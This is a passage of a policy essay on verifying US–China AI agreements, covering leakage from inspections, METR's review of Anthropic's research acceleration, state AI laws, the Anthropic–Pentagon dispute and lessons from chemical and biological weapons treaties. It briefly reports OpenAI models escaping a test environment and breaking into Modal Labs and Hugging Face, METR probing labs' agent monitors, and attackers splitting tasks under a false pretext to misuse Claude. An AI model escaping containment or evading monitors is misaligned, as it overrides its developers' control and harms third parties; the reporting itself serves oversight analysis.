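A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. The weights of the example model contain 1.6 trillion bits, so answers like this could never give them away, but the answers could reveal smaller secrets. If a verifier can repeatedly ask whether a run used more than a certain amount of computation, changing the amount each time, ten answers can narrow the figure to about a thousandth of the original range. The parties would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often a verifier could ask them, which would make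 it harder to follow up on something unexpected.

### What leaks anyway

Answers that are harmless on their own can reveal a secret when put together. Daley points out that a series of routine reports might reveal how often a lab runs experiments, and a pattern of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these with satellite images, power use, job advertisements and scientific papers to work out when the next model is due. A government might mainly want to hide how weak it is, as Britain did in the 1930s. The rival can also store the reports and analyse them again years later with better AI, so the host has to consider what future systems might find in them.

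Better analysis therefore helps a verifier both detect a breach and infer things it was never meant to learn. Daley describes the result as a loop. A government that fears such inferences supplies less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. So a technically better monitor can make agreement harder.

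It can also make agreement easier. According to Coe and Vaynman, American and Soviet talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded a few years later because satellites could by then monitor missiles without inspectors. The effect depends on where the data come from. If AI extracts more from photographs a rival already has, the other state loses nothing extra by signing an agreement, but signing becomes riskier if AI extracts more from records that only the agreement would provide. Most evidence about training and use would come from such records, so Daley's loop is a more serious problem for checking training and use than for finding large data centres.

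Daley proposes what he calls filterability. The monitoring system should use technical means to separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the host should be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six small verification tasks, but Daley does not think this shows that a whole system could withstand a hostile state. No such safeguard could limit what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

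### Sharing the tools

Working together on verification can transfer know-how even if the inspections reveal no secrets. For example, Baker and colleagues would offer technical help to inefficient operators, which would let a rival get more computing power from the same chips. An enclosure that keeps spies out of a monitored chip could protect a military chip just as well.

The Americans and British took a similar risk in 1994, when they gave Russia a confidential account of their own former weapons programmes. Kelly thinks such accounts are valuable and that keeping them confidential limits the danger of spreading weapons knowledge. But the two countries suspected that Russia was still running a weapons programme, and Russia offered nothing comparable at that meeting.

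Tests of verification equipment raise the same concern, because a list of the tricks that fooled a monitor would also show cheats how to fool it. Daley suggests that a panel trusted by both sides could run the sensitive tests and publish its conclusions and margins of error, but not the methods.

Some kinds of cooperation are much safer than others. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, and better seismology does little to help anyone build a bomb. In AI, the methods for hashing data, splitting the light in a cable and drawing random samples are already public, so rivals could test them together without giving much away. Working together on secure chips, or on software that makes models run faster, would be riskier because both are much closer to the technology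 that American export controls are meant to keep from China.

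## What labs can show about themselves and their customers

Agreed inspections and trusted monitoring devices do not yet exist for AI, so a foreign government that wants to know what a lab is doing has to rely largely on the lab's own account. A dishonest lab would claim to be keeping its promises just as an honest one would, so a rival learns almost nothing from the claim alone. The claim is more credible if an outsider has checked it or if the lab would face serious consequences for lying.

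What a lab can show depends partly on what it can know. Labs make claims about how they train their models, how their staff use unreleased models, and what their customers do. A lab has full records of its training and can log everything its staff do with a model, but it may know little more about a customer than what they pay.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The question concerns both training and the internal use of unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staffing and the use of AI. Its team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. METR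 took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

The published part of METR's case centres on an index of benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

A rival watching from outside would probably have missed this acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training computation did not explain it, so counting Anthropic's chips would not have revealed it. Studying Anthropic's products would not have worked much better. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looked only at the public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the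 pace had not changed.

The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" want a way to confirm that labs have slowed down, and METR's method might provide part of one. Suppose a lab promised to return to its old pace. If METR's errors stayed the same in proportion, its interval would be about 0.8 to 1.5 times the old pace for a lab that kept the promise, and 1.5 to 2.8 times for a lab still working at 1.9 times that pace. These ranges barely touch, so METR could probably tell the two labs apart. But its estimate for Anthropic varied from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, so the parties would have to agree on the analysis in advance. They would also need to wait for enough new scores (METR had a year's worth).

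The method also depends on the lab handing over all its scores. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. A lab that wanted to appear slow could leave out its best model. METR conceded after its first such review, in 2025, that its practices would not be robust against a developer who tried to game them. Anthropic also had less reason to hide fast progress than a lab under a treaty would. It had just filed to sell shares to the public (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*), and investors may like to hear that a company is speeding up.

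### What Anthropic removed

The terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether any findings depended on the missing material. METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they protected. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

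That is a reasonable aim, but it means the evidence a rival would most want to check is also what the company has most reason to withhold from it. Mowshowitz repeats a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full findings, but the Chinese government cannot do that.

A rival could still learn something from METR's record of disagreeing with Anthropic, because a reviewer under the company's control would be unlikely to publish such criticism. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

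The risk report that METR reviewed in November also shows how much a lab can hide without lying. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. The public statement may have been accurate, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

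Outsiders sometimes learn how a lab uses its AI internally because that use harms someone else. When OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment in July 2026, they broke into Modal Labs as well as Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the intrusion, so the public did not have to rely entirely on OpenAI's account. Most internal work has no outside witness. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 80 percent of its internal code, but a foreign government cannot check that figure. Outsiders can test the safeguards around such work if the labs let them. For example, METR has tried to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal AI agents.

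### What the law will require

METR got access because Anthropic invited it. Several American states now require some disclosure by law, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains. Illinois goes furthest, with what Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals before Congress, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

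| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties or powers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |
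| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Federal evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Federal approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

California's law also requires large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests, so a rival would not see them.

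The penalties are small. A first violation in New York can cost up to $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. The state laws also may not last. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in autumn 2026 that would have overridden some of them. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's head of federal affairs as saying the draft did not include everything Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz doubted that the draft was clearly better than passing nothing.

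Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development of leading models in ways that independent auditors can check. That may be true within one country. An audit under American law could show the US government that a company was not deceiving it, but Chinese officials also have to consider that the company and the US government might be deceiving them together. The US government, which wants to reassure China, could also license the auditors, decide what they may publish and keep them away from secret military work. METR is independent of the companies it assesses, but it belongs to a US government consortium on AI safety and works with Britain's AI Security Institute. A Chinese official might not regard it as neutral, just as an American official would probably doubt an auditor with similar ties to the Chinese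 government.

A domestic audit still makes it harder for a government and a company to carry out a deception together. The government would need both the company's managers and the auditors to lie or stay silent, and any of them might talk. Whistleblower laws also help, although they may not protect someone who reveals classified work.

### What labs see of their customers

When people use a model through a lab's own service, their requests pass through the lab's computers or those of a cloud company that hosts the model. Software there can scan the requests for signs of abuse, and the lab can ban the user. Labs publish some of what they find. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The attackers had split the job into innocent-looking tasks and claimed to be testing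 a client's defences, which was in effect a false declaration of purpose.

Such reports show that labs can sometimes detect when a user lies about their purpose. But the lab chooses which cases to publish, and the accused government cannot examine the logs. The reports also can't show how much abuse the lab missed.

Labs can see much less of how a model is used once a customer downloads its weights and runs them elsewhere. Some business customers also have zero-retention contracts, under which the lab deletes each request soon after answering it. Software may still block an obviously dangerous request, but the lab can't later check its records for a series of questions that each looked harmless but together helped someone plan an attack.

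Labs know least about how their models are used on classified networks. The best public evidence comes from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts that neither side disputed. Anthropic cannot read the military's requests to Claude. Special government versions of Claude give each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitoring software cannot block anything. Once the military has installed a model, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. The company therefore has no technical means of enforcing its contractual limits on military use.

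### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their terms of use were looser than the public's and allowed offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the defence department told Anthropic to drop all restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but insisted on those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

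Anthropic wanted a promise about how the military would use its model, and the Defense Department wanted assurance that no supplier could limit a lawful operation. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said he would otherwise declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the department issued supply chain risk designations under two laws.

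The cases reached opposite results. On 27 August, the California court set aside a designation made under a law that covers supply chain risk. The law defines that risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The judge held that openly insisting on contract terms was not sabotage, and that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Officials had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. In court they dropped that claim and argued that the company might poison a future version.

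On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) gives the court's reasoning. The designation rested on a 2018 law covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic probably had noble intentions, but held that motives did not matter. Anthropic pointed out that it had no remote off switch, but the majority was not persuaded, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version and the military would need new versions. Anthropic's influence over its own model could therefore count as a security risk.

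Judge Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deception and subversion, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same treatment.

The majority said it did not disagree with the California decision, because the two laws define the risk differently. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Supporters of the government think the California court gave too little weight to the military's needs. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects that commanders cannot be sure they can rely on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses.

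### A lab asked to vouch for its government

Suppose China asked an American lab to confirm that the US military was not using the lab's model in autonomous weapons. If the lab's contract with the government banned such use, the lab could produce the contract. That would show what the government had promised, but the government could later demand new terms, as it did with Anthropic. If the model ran on a classified network, the lab would have no records to check whether the military was keeping the promise.

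The lab could try to build the limit into the model by training it to refuse to select targets. The appeals court did not consider treaties or promises to foreign governments, but on the majority's reading, a company that trained its model this way without the government's consent could be a supply chain risk, however good its reasons. A lab that obtained military logs and passed them to a rival would be a much more obvious risk. So a lab could give meaningful evidence about military use only with its government's consent, and that evidence would be only as trustworthy as the government.

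The dispute may also affect which companies supply the military. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. If suppliers that ask questions lose their contracts, the remaining suppliers will tend to be those that can tell a verifier the least.

The department's refusal is weak evidence that it plans to build autonomous weapons. A government with such plans would reject the restriction, but so might one that objected only to giving a company a veto. The refusal is also compatible with the pledge Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit nine months later, because a human can approve the start of a major operation in which autonomous weapons then choose their own targets. Still, a Chinese official could reasonably ask why Washington would accept a limit from Beijing that it would not accept from a supplier.

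### How chemical firms report

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a chemical firm reports only its own work to the national authority, the state declares its military sites, and OPCW inspectors can check both. The firm therefore has to be truthful only about matters it knows, and the state cannot use the firm's ignorance of military work to avoid disclosing it.

AI labs could report in a similar way. A lab knows which model it delivered, to whom and under what terms. It could give a national authority a hash of the weights to compare with the customer's declaration. The regulator that the congressional bills would create in the Commerce Department might eventually serve as that authority. But reports under the state laws do not go to any foreign or international body.

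Delivery records would also be less useful for AI than for chemicals. A chemical inspector can ask where every tonne went, but a record that the military received a model does not show how many copies the military made, and a model used for one purpose remains fully available for others.

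## Acting on suspicion before it is too late

A gap in a log or a failed re-run gives a verifier grounds for suspicion but rarely proves a breach. A government then has to ask for an explanation, judge it, and decide what to do if it is unconvincing. Meanwhile, the suspected work may be continuing. The biological treaty has very little procedure for this, while the chemical treaty has a detailed one, though no state has used its strongest part.

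### Challenge inspections

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, encourages a state that doubts another's compliance to ask that state about it first. The accused state has ten days to answer. If the accuser is not satisfied, it can ask again through the OPCW's Executive Council, which may have experts examine the evidence. The accuser can also skip these steps and request a challenge inspection of any place another member controls, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse.

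The request must describe the suspected breach and include the information behind the suspicion. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all 41 members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. By contrast, the abandoned biological protocol would have required a majority in favour before a team could enter a suspect facility.

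The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the timetable. The hours below are counted from the inspection team's arrival at the point of entry, usually an airport, and apply to an undeclared site.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The accused state learns which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after arrival | The host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
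| 36 hours | The team reaches the perimeter |
| 108 hours | The team gets inside |
| 192 hours | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |
| 30 days after the inspection | The team submits its final report |

Inspectors can enter a declared chemical plant within 27 hours, according to a timeline in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin*. The host has four times as long to prepare an undeclared site, where a violator would be more likely to work.

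While they wait, inspectors can sample air, soil and waste water in a strip around the perimeter, and check departing lorries under managed access. They may not search people or private cars. This limit would matter little if the host were hiding tonnes of nerve agent, but someone could carry a model's weights out on a small drive.

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) stated that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, and no request appears to have become public since then. The risks to the accuser probably explain much of this. The accuser has to reveal some of its evidence, which might expose a spy. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim innocence, even if it spent the 108 hours cleaning up. The accused might also retaliate by requesting an inspection of the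 accuser, and the Council can consider making an accuser that has abused the procedure pay toward the inspection.

States have also had milder options. The OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Ukraine, Britain and other countries, often because the host wanted help after an attack. In March 2026, the five European governments that had accused Russia of poisoning Navalny used the clarification procedure. Russia replied eight days later, within the time limit, but the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) shows that France was still pursuing the matter in May. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that wants more pressure on Russia, had urged members to go further and begin a formal investigation.

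The long disuse also has practical effects. By May 2025, 51 member states had not told the OPCW where an inspection team could enter the country, and 20 had given no usable information about visas. A team with a legal right to arrive within hours might be delayed at the border.

### Consultation and the Security Council

Under Article V of the BWC, members promise to consult one another and cooperate to solve problems. Any member can call a formal meeting about a suspicion, and states have done so twice. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft, and the members who examined the charge could not reach a conclusion. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories, and the meeting ended without agreement.

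Russia then became the first state to take a complaint to the Security Council under Article VI. Only China joined it in voting for an inquiry. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Western governments called the accusations baseless, but a veto would probably defeat even a well-founded complaint against a permanent member. The UN secretary-general can investigate alleged attacks with biological weapons, but not a laboratory whose products nobody has yet used.

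### How real cheating came to light

The Soviet biological programme first attracted serious suspicion after anthrax escaped from the plant at Sverdlovsk in April 1979 and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation, and Moscow blamed tainted meat. American intelligence had satellite images and reports from émigrés, but these did not settle the cause, and the treaty provided no inspectors. Pasechnik's defection ten years later revealed the scale of the programme, and the visits that followed confirmed parts of it. A second defector, Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, revealed more in 1992.

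That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that military work had caused the outbreak 13 years earlier. American scientists who visited the city then plotted where the victims had been on one day and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

Iraq had to accept inspectors under the ceasefire that ended the Gulf War. In 1991 a team from UNSCOM, the UN commission running the inspections, visited Al Hakam, a guarded site in the desert south-west of Baghdad. Iraq said the plant was for making animal feed from single-celled organisms. Its remoteness and widely spaced buildings made the inspectors suspicious, but its fermenters could have made feed or weapons.

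The cover story fell apart over growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Using information from governments and suppliers, UNSCOM established that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of it in 1988. Iraq said this was for hospital tests, but its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. The order would have lasted them almost two centuries, though the powder keeps for only about five years. The inspectors then compared what Iraq had bought with what they could find:

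missing medium = 39 tonnes imported − 22 tonnes found = 17 tonnes

Iraq claimed that rioters had destroyed the missing 17 tonnes, but had no convincing evidence. In July 1995 it admitted producing anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin at Al Hakam, but still denied putting them in weapons. Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with these agents. Kelly credited a defector with ending Iraq's denials, but the accounts had already forced the first admission. Exposing the programme still took four years, even though Iraq was under heavy sanctions and the inspectors had far more power than two equal states would give each other.

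Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013, and the OPCW verified the destruction of everything Syria declared, but inspectors soon noticed gaps in the declaration. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) records 26 outstanding issues reported since 2014, of which only seven had been resolved by May 2026. Meanwhile, President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons (Koblentz, *Chemical Security Is National Security*, 2026). Inspectors had known for years that the declaration was unreliable but could not find what was missing.

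OPCW inspectors in Syria made progress only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government let them visit undeclared sites, and former weapons experts agreed to interviews. The OPCW now had information about more than 100 suspect locations beyond the 26 that Assad's government had declared. In May 2026 its team found dozens of undeclared munitions. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW put the total at more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, along with ingredients for sarin, according to The New Arab's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered*.

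Flatoff (2026) writes in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that some of the rockets were of the type Assad's forces used in the 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta. By June the new government had handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. Even so, the ambassador did not expect the declaration to ever be completely accurate. At one site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after the OPCW learned of them.

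In both Iraq and Syria, inspectors found discrepancies in the accounts well before anyone could show them the weapons. Intelligence helped them most when it gave them something specific to check against a declaration, such as a supplier's sales figures. Insiders could explain what the equipment was for, but most talked only after they had fled or their government had fallen.

### Breakout time

A developer could finish training a banned AI model much sooner than inspectors exposed any of these programmes. Breakout time is the time a violator needs to get from the start of a breach to a decisive gain. Verification allows a useful response only if:

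breakout time > time to notice + time to confirm + time for the response to work

Suppose a state secretly switches a declared cluster of 10,000 H100-class chips to a banned training run. Its rival allows ten days for an explanation, then requests an inspection on the chemical treaty's slowest timetable. The inspection ends 8.5 days after notification and the final report arrives 30 days later, so confirmation comes about 49 days after the rival notices the breach. To this the table adds the time needed to notice it, which is one day with continuous logs, 30 with monthly accounts and 365 with yearly inspections. The table assumes that the chips run at 40 percent of their peak speed and that the violator gains what it wants as soon as the run ends.

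| Size of secret run | Time to finish | Continuous logs | Monthly accounts | Yearly inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | 3 weeks too late | 7 weeks too late | 13 months too late |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 289 days | 8 months to spare | 7 months to spare | 4 months too late |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 years | 46 months to spare | 45 months to spare | 34 months to spare |

Switching from yearly to monthly checks makes more difference than switching from monthly to continuous ones, unless the run is short enough to finish within weeks. Larger sites make runs shorter: with 100,000 chips, the violator would finish the 10²⁶ run in 29 days, before the final report on it was ready. The rival could act almost four weeks sooner by relying on the inspectors' preliminary report, which is due three days after they return to base.

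The violator could gain what it wants later or sooner than assumed. A finished model still needs testing, and an army may take months to make use of it, which would give the rival more time. But a state could fine-tune a permitted model for cyberattacks in half an hour, and no inspection could arrive in that time.

These figures also apply only to declared chips. A hidden cluster sends no logs, so a rival would have to rely on the methods for finding secret sites or on someone revealing it. If exposure took four years, as it did in Iraq, a hidden cluster of the same size could finish even the largest run in the table.

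A violation detected late is also harder to correct in AI. In August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the aerial bombs found in Syria (Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026)). Inspectors could watch a developer delete a model, but they could not be sure that nobody had kept a copy.

### Logs and whistleblowers

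A cheating site owner can erase a computer log in seconds, so continuous logging gives the verifier evidence before an inspection begins. Each log entry includes a hash of the previous one, and the site sends the latest hash to the verifier every hour. If the owner later rewrites last month's record, its hashes will no longer match those the verifier holds.

The owner can still write a false entry, so the verifier has to check a sample of entries against re-runs, network taps or power readings. The owner can also cut the connection, so the two sides would need to agree on how long a log may go without updates before this counts as a breach, and what evidence of a power cut or broken equipment would excuse a longer gap. If the limit were a week, a cluster of 10,000 chips could do about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of unrecorded work during each gap, more than twice the training limit that Scher and colleagues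 propose.

People can reveal information that is missing from the logs. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, because they have strong precedents and can test many kinds of claim. For example, an engineer may know that a "logistics" model is really for choosing targets, which measurements of chips cannot show.

The more people work on a secret project, the more likely it should be to leak, just as more random checks of a training run are more likely to catch a violation. If each person independently had a 0.5 percent chance of talking in a given year, a project of 200 people would have a 63 percent chance of exposure that year, and a project of 20 people about 10 percent. But the chances are not independent, because fear of the same secret police can silence everyone. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, yet some 15 years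 passed before Pasechnik reached Britain. A secret AI project might also need far fewer people, especially if AI does most of the programming.

Protection could make people more willing to talk. Someone who might go to prison for exposing a state secret needs more than a law against dismissal. An agreement could require each state to exempt reports to the verifier from its secrecy laws and to let inspectors interview staff without officials present. In 2002 the Security Council went further and gave inspectors in Iraq the right to interview people abroad and take their families out with them. Washington and Beijing seem very unlikely to accept that for their own weapons engineers, though either might agree to private interviews at civilian labs.

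### Most alarms are false

More checks produce more false alarms as well as more discoveries. Suppose two governments run 1,000 checks a year, two of which happen to examine real breaches. Each check has a 1 percent error rate, so it wrongly flags 1 percent of honest work and misses 1 percent of breaches:

false alarms = 998 × 0.01 ≈ 10

true alarms = 2 × 0.99 ≈ 2

About ten of the twelve alarms would be false, even though each check is 99 percent accurate. If every alarm led to a challenge inspection, there would be one a month, whereas the chemical treaty's members have not requested any in almost three decades. Officials would probably start ignoring the alarms, or use them to attack an agreement they already disliked.

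A second check with the same error rate but an independent method would cut the expected number of false alarms from ten to about 0.1, while keeping nearly all the true ones. A site that failed both checks would be about 95 percent likely to be in breach. Repeating the first check would be less useful, since a faulty power meter would probably give the same wrong reading twice.

The governments could therefore agree on a sequence of responses. After one alarm, the verifier would run a different check within a few days. If the site failed that check too, the owner would have to let inspectors in under managed access and stop the suspect job, so that a violator could not benefit from delay. Stopping the job at the first alarm would give a violator less time but would also interrupt honest work. If ten false alarms a year each halted a site for ten days, the sites would lose 100 site-days, or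 about 0.3 percent of the total if the agreement covered 100 sites. That loss seems acceptable, unless a rival could choose which site to halt and did so just before an important launch.

### What follows a confirmed breach

Daley describes an AI agreement in which the parties decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. The international record suggests why this is wise. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil 2024) reviews how the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have dealt with violations, and finds that both depend on the Security Council and the major powers for serious penalties. When whistleblowers exposed Iran's secret nuclear work, the IAEA confirmed a violation, and Security Council sanctions helped produce the 2015 deal, which the United States left three years later.

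Penalties for Syria were slower and weaker. The OPCW's members suspended its voting rights in April 2021, four years after Assad's forces used sarin at Khan Shaykhun, while Russia blocked stronger action in the Security Council. The members said Syria could recover its rights once it had completed a list of measures. As of May 2026 it had completed none of them, but the OPCW restored its vote in July, citing what it called a significant change in circumstances (Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026)). Rewarding a cooperative new government was reasonable, but it showed that members can change the terms of a penalty when the politics change.

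The United States and China could each veto any Security Council action over an AI breach, so they would have to rely on consequences they could impose themselves. The simplest would be to let either side drop its own limits if the other committed a confirmed breach or refused to admit inspectors. This would deter a violator only if the complying side could catch up before the violator benefited from the breach. A government that had paused its training runs might therefore want to keep its chips and staff ready to resume, though its rival could mistake this for preparing to break the agreement.

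### Three inspections or seven

A government cannot work out how much doubt to accept from an error rate or a deadline. In the 1963 test-ban talks, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to tolerate, rather than technical experts' findings. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording.

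Science could not have settled the matter, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose seismologists detected 100 ambiguous tremors in a year, five of which were secret tests, and inspectors chose which ones to investigate at random. Three inspections would have had a 14 percent chance of including at least one test, and seven would have had a 31 percent chance. A government that demanded near certainty would have rejected both numbers, but one that thought a modest risk of exposure would deter cheating, or that a few secret tests would make little military difference, could have accepted three.

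Two governments could disagree about AI in the same way even if they trusted the same instruments. A government that expects to recover from a rival's secret training run can accept a fairly high chance of missing one. But a government that thinks a single missed run could give its rival a permanent lead may reject an agreement that would catch nine breaches out of ten.
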